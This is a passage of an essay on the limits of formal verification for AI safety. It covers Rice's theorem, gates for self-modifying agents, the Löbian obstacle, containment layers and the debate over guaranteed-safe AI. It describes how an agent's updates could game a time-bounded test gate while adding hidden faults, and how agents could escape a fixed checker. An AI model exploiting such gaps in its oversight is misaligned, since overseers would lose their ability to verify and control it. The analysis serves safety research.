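A particular logic may still be unable to prove that an individual safe program is safe. Consider a program that searches for a contradiction in a logic T and mails the attacker if it finds one. If T is consistent, the program never sends anything. But Gödel showed that a consistent logic strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so T cannot prove this program safe. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that are true in every model of the axioms, and the safety of this program is not one of them. Omohundro therefore overstates the theorem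 when he argues that it gives every safety property a system really has a formal proof. In practice, a company can refuse to run any program that arrives without a proof, and it would lose little by refusing this one.

Researchers also disagree about how far Rice's theorem applies to AI. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues used computability theory to argue that nobody could contain a superintelligence. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, developed a different formalism and found that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether containment, intelligence or morality is decidable for an arbitrary machine.

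### Agents that change themselves

Some agents propose changes to their own prompts, code or tools, and an automatic gate, such as a set of tests, decides whether to install each change. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, ask whether such a gate can be reliable. Let J(p) be the true quality of program p, and let V(p, q) = 1 mean that the gate lets q replace p. The gate is sound if it accepts only improvements:

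V(p, q) = 1 ⇒ J(q) > J(p).

It is complete if it accepts every improvement:

J(q) > J(p) ⇒ V(p, q) = 1.

No gate that always reaches a decision can accept every program that improves on the current one and reject every program that doesn't. Suppose the score J is 1 for a program that outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 for any other program. Start with a program p that outputs 0. Then write a program q that runs the gate on the pair (p, q) and outputs 0 if the gate accepts, or 1 if it rejects. (Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code.) The gate must then either accept a q that is no better than p or reject a q that is an improvement. The same limit applies to a gate that decides partly at random, with an error rate of at most one third.

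A gate can still be sound if it gives up completeness. For example, it could install only changes that come with a proof of improvement, and so reject some good changes that lack one. Moser and colleagues also show that a gate can find improvements reliably if it limits both the running time of each test and the number of proposals. But such a gate measures only a bounded score, and they construct a series of updates in which this score rises every time while the true score falls. If the tests stop after an hour, for instance, each update could improve the agent's performance in the first hour and add a fault that appears in the second.

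Gumbau Mezquita concludes more broadly that a self-modifying system can keep its certificate only once it has stopped changing its behaviour. The reason is that no algorithm can tell in general whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. This holds for certificates about the agent itself, but a proof about a containment layer stays valid when the agent changes, as long as the agent cannot change the layer. Gumbau Mezquita says containment sacrifices generality, speed or exactness. The experiments with label checks support this, since the checks blocked many harmless calls.

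### Why an agent cannot trust its successor's proofs in advance

An agent might also build a more capable successor. It can't predict everything the successor will do, or the successor would not be more capable. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) compares a military drone with an artificial general that runs a whole war. Program verification could ensure that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. The general has far more freedom to invent strategies, so reasoning about it has to be more abstract.

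One natural idea is to have the successor act only on proofs. Suppose both agents use the same logic T, and the successor takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. Write □φ for "T has a proof of φ". By reading the successor's code, the first agent can establish □safe(a) for any action a that the successor will take. To conclude that the action really is safe, it needs

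□safe(a) → safe(a).

This looks harmless, since it says only that T's proofs can be believed. But Löb proved in 1955 that, for any logic T that includes ordinary arithmetic,

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The first agent can therefore prove the implication only for actions that it can already prove safe by itself, so it would have to do the successor's reasoning in advance. If T instead included the implication for every statement as an axiom, T would prove everything, including 0 = 1.

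The proof uses a sentence L that refers to its own provability. T proves that L is equivalent to "□L → φ".

1. T proves □L → □φ. If L has a proof, then so does "□L → φ". T can also confirm that L has a proof, and the two together give a proof of φ.
2. Suppose T also proves □φ → φ. Then, by step 1, it proves □L → φ.
3. The statement in step 2 is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
4. T can confirm that proof, so it proves □L.
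5. Steps 2 and 4 together prove φ.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in 2013, while studying "tiling" agents, which can approve successors similar to themselves. Giving each successor a weaker logic than its predecessor's avoids the obstacle, because a stronger logic can prove a weaker one sound, but after enough generations the agents can prove very little.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways round this. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), their constructions give an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next, and none falls below a chosen level of deductive strength. One construction has the odd side effect that the agents' logic proves a standard set theory to be contradictory. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that results of this kind cover only limited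 ways of making decisions, such as accepting any outcome above a threshold. It also describes how agents that trust their future selves without any reason may put off a task forever, because they can always do it later.

Later work has changed the logic or weakened the goal. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they include self-referring sentences, and proposes two replacements that stay consistent. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) aims only for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

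A fixed checker avoids much of the problem. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the second agent prove theorems but not act, or restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. A comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about tiling agents, similarly proposes keeping a "fixed meta level" while the rest of the AI becomes more powerful. Löb's theorem limits trust in proofs that have not yet been checked. If the successor has to submit a proof with each action, the checker can verify that proof and accept it without assuming its own soundness in general.

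People still have to judge from outside whether the checker's axioms are true, as they do with any proof checker. The Löbian obstacle also returns if the agent is allowed to replace the checker with a more capable one, or to build a successor that can act without the checker's approval.

### Can a system be safe, trusted and generally intelligent?

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can have all three of these properties. The theorem depends on their definitions:

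- A system is **safe** if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- It is **trusted** if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an **AGI** if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Their argument resembles the one about self-modifying agents. Let A be a system that checks whether programs always finish, and for simplicity suppose A always returns an answer. A program G runs A on G's own code. If A returns "G always finishes", G loops forever. Otherwise, G stops at once. The answer "G always finishes" would therefore be false, so if A is safe, it never returns that answer, and G stops. Anyone who assumes that A is safe has this short proof that G always finishes, but A can never return that answer.

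The result also holds for finite problems. For any size T, there is a graph of that size with a short proof that one point cannot be reached from another, but a safe, trusted system that runs for slightly fewer than T steps has to answer "don't know" when asked about it. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar theorem for systems that state probabilities and may be wrong by up to 0.25.

The proofs are sound, but the result is much narrower than the title suggests because the paper defines safety by what an agent claims rather than what it does. An agent that mails Michelle's deals to an attacker is safe if it makes no false claims, and even an agent that can only read a calendar is unsafe if it gets one question about a program wrong.

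The definition of trust gives humans their advantage because it lets them, but not A, assume in a proof that A is safe. The same system could therefore count as an AGI while nobody trusts it and stop counting as one once people do, even if its abilities don't change. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that developers could train a new system to solve G, though it would fail on a version of G built around itself. They also don't claim that humans reason better than AI in general.

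The definition of AGI is just as strict, because a single failure disqualifies a system. A safe, trusted system could still solve a vast number of useful problems. In practice, a plan verifier must sometimes decline to approve an acceptable plan, such as one whose steps depend on the verifier's own verdict. Verifiers that reject whatever they cannot prove already do this.

### A plan that passes every check

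None of these theorems explains how an agent with correct proofs can cause ordinary accidents. Suppose a housing company's agent manages repairs in a block of flats. Its policy allows it to book approved firms in working hours, within a budget, and to send notices to residents about work it has booked. One week it proposes this plan:

```
book(alarm_service, Tuesday 09:00–12:00)
book(roof_repair, Tuesday 10:00–16:00)
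notify(residents, "Engineers will be working on the fire alarm on
                   Tuesday morning. Please ignore any alarms.")
```

A verifier proves that the plan satisfies every rule, and a monitor allows each call. On Tuesday the roofers' gas torch starts a fire. The smoke detectors are switched off for the service. A neighbour presses the alarm button, but most residents stay in their flats because of the notice.

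Part of the problem is that actions can be safe separately but dangerous together. For example, repairing a roof with a torch is dangerous while the fire alarm is being serviced. A developer who thinks of this can forbid torch work while the detectors are off, and a plan verifier can enforce the rule on every path. Thinking of every dangerous combination is much harder, because an agent with 50 kinds of action has 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible triples. If two separate agents book the two jobs, neither plan contains the combination, so enforcing the rule also requires a shared record of what both agents have booked.

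The tool's contract may also have been wrong. Perhaps the roofers used cold adhesive when the developer described their service, and switched to torches later. Software tools change in the same way when an update alters what a call does but not its name. A developer can keep using a fixed version of a software tool, but can't do this with a roofing firm. A monitor can test whether each result meets the contract, but only after the call has had its effect.

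The notice caused harm through the people who read it. They were permitted recipients, and engineers really were working on the alarm. To prove that a notice is harmless, the verifier would need a model of how residents respond to it. Let R be everything that could really happen, M everything the model allows, and H all the harmful outcomes. Then

if R ⊆ M and M ∩ H = ∅, then R ∩ H = ∅.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls such a model a sound overapproximation. It must include everything that can happen, and it may also include things that never do. For example, a model can state that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without giving its exact value.

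M is hard to choose when it has to include people. If the model lets residents do anything, some may stay in a burning building after any notice, so the verifier has to reject every notice. A narrower model could leave out things real residents do. One commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. No theorem forbids one, but it would have to bound how people respond to any text an agent might write. The company could instead limit the agent to notices that a fire-safety officer has approved. The proof would then show only that the agent used an approved notice, and residents would depend on the officer's judgement.

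### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that obstacles like these will prevent strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. It responds to Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for provably safe machines and to the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues. Omohundro replied in the discussion, and Ammann wrote a longer reply.

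Dickson starts from the premise that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that certain internal bugs would not make its landing software fail. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software, so the proof did not cover most of the risk.

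Omohundro replied that physicists do have complete laws for everyday conditions, and that engineers build reliable bridges from simpler models whose limits they know. The laws are of little use here if nobody can compute what they imply for a human body. The bridge argument is stronger, but it assumes that the designer wants the bridge to stand. Another participant pointed out that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably design one that followed all the rules. An AI system with a harmful goal, or one that an attacker controls, would search for such gaps in the rules.

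Existing proofs about physical systems depend on assumptions of this kind. A 2015 formal verification of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, assumes that aircraft respond correctly to the system's advice and have no mechanical faults. These assumptions are reasonable for trained pilots in well-maintained aircraft, and regulators can enforce them, but few AI agents work in such a controlled setting.

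The next objection is that even a perfect model needs data about the present state of the world. Dickson mentions a Google project that took years to map about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann answers that a model doesn't need complete data if it leaves unknown quantities open. That is a good answer for a temperature, where a range of possible starting values still leads to a useful bound. But for a new virus in a human body, the possible effects may range from no symptoms to death, which is too wide a bound to be useful.

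Ammann also suggests a way to work with guarantees that cover only a short time. Instead of proving that an advanced controller will always be safe, a verifier can check that a simple backup controller could still bring the system back to safety after the next few steps. If the check fails, the backup takes over. This works for a heating system but not for an email containing a secret, because no backup can retrieve the secret once someone has read it.

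A commenter on Ammann's post dismissed the idea that useful overapproximations are feasible. This is partly right, but how far it holds depends on the application. Engineers can bound a temperature today, but nobody has shown how to bound the effects of persuasion. The commenter also argued that monitoring a system during operation would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. This is mistaken, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and a monitor can detect signs that the model is wrong.

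Dickson's third objection is that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so no simulation will soon establish that a new DNA sequence is harmless. Omohundro replied that, under his and Tegmark's proposal, a biosafety board would approve sequences, and the proof would show that a DNA synthesiser makes only sequences the board has signed. He said they had never proposed to compute whether a sequence is harmless.

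This proposal is much more practical. A list of approved sequences also stops newly designed viruses, but every legitimate new sequence has to wait for approval, and the board may make mistakes. The proposal is weaker than the scenario in Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper, where an AI that designs biochemicals produces only designs that are provably safe for humans. Dickson's objection defeats that scenario but does not apply to the signature check. The remaining difficulty, which Dickson also raises, is how a buyer can know that the physical synthesiser matches the one in the proof. Checking this takes inspections and tamper-resistant hardware.

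### What cheaper proofs change

In his fourth objection, Dickson accepted that AI would help find proofs but doubted that it would soon help much with building models and writing specifications. He expected major help with those tasks only from superintelligence, if at all, which would be too late for near-term threats. Omohundro was more optimistic. He cited experts who expected that by 2026 AI would prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD, and he thought this would lead to many safety applications.

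Theorem proving has advanced beyond that forecast. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture, assumed by many other results, about the difficulty of a basic logic problem. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, October 2026) reports that the refutation came with a proof checked in Lean. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, October 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems, with a version in Lean.

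AI systems that find proofs cannot get around Rice's theorem, which is proven, unlike the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that could turn out to be false. But they make the alternatives that the theorem permits much less work. If AI can find proofs for most good programs, a company that runs only proven programs rejects fewer good ones, and so does a gate that accepts only proven self-improvements. Developers could also try to verify Cedar's Rust engine, or a containment layer for an agent framework far larger than PocketFlow.

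In all these cases, somebody can state exactly what the proof should show. Researchers had also stated the two conjectures precisely years before AI settled them. Nobody has stated "this notice will not endanger the residents" as precisely. A better prover also does not improve the hospital's model of its deliveries. If the model omits strikes, a better prover would find the same certificate faster, and the ward could still run out of its drug.

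AI can also draft formal descriptions from engineering manuals, suggest events that a model leaves out, and search for plans that satisfy every rule but still end in a listed harm. Such a search could have found the danger of booking the roofers while the alarm was being serviced, but only if the model recorded that the roofers use a torch. If the model still listed cold adhesive, the search would have missed the danger, and somebody would have had to ask the roofing firm.
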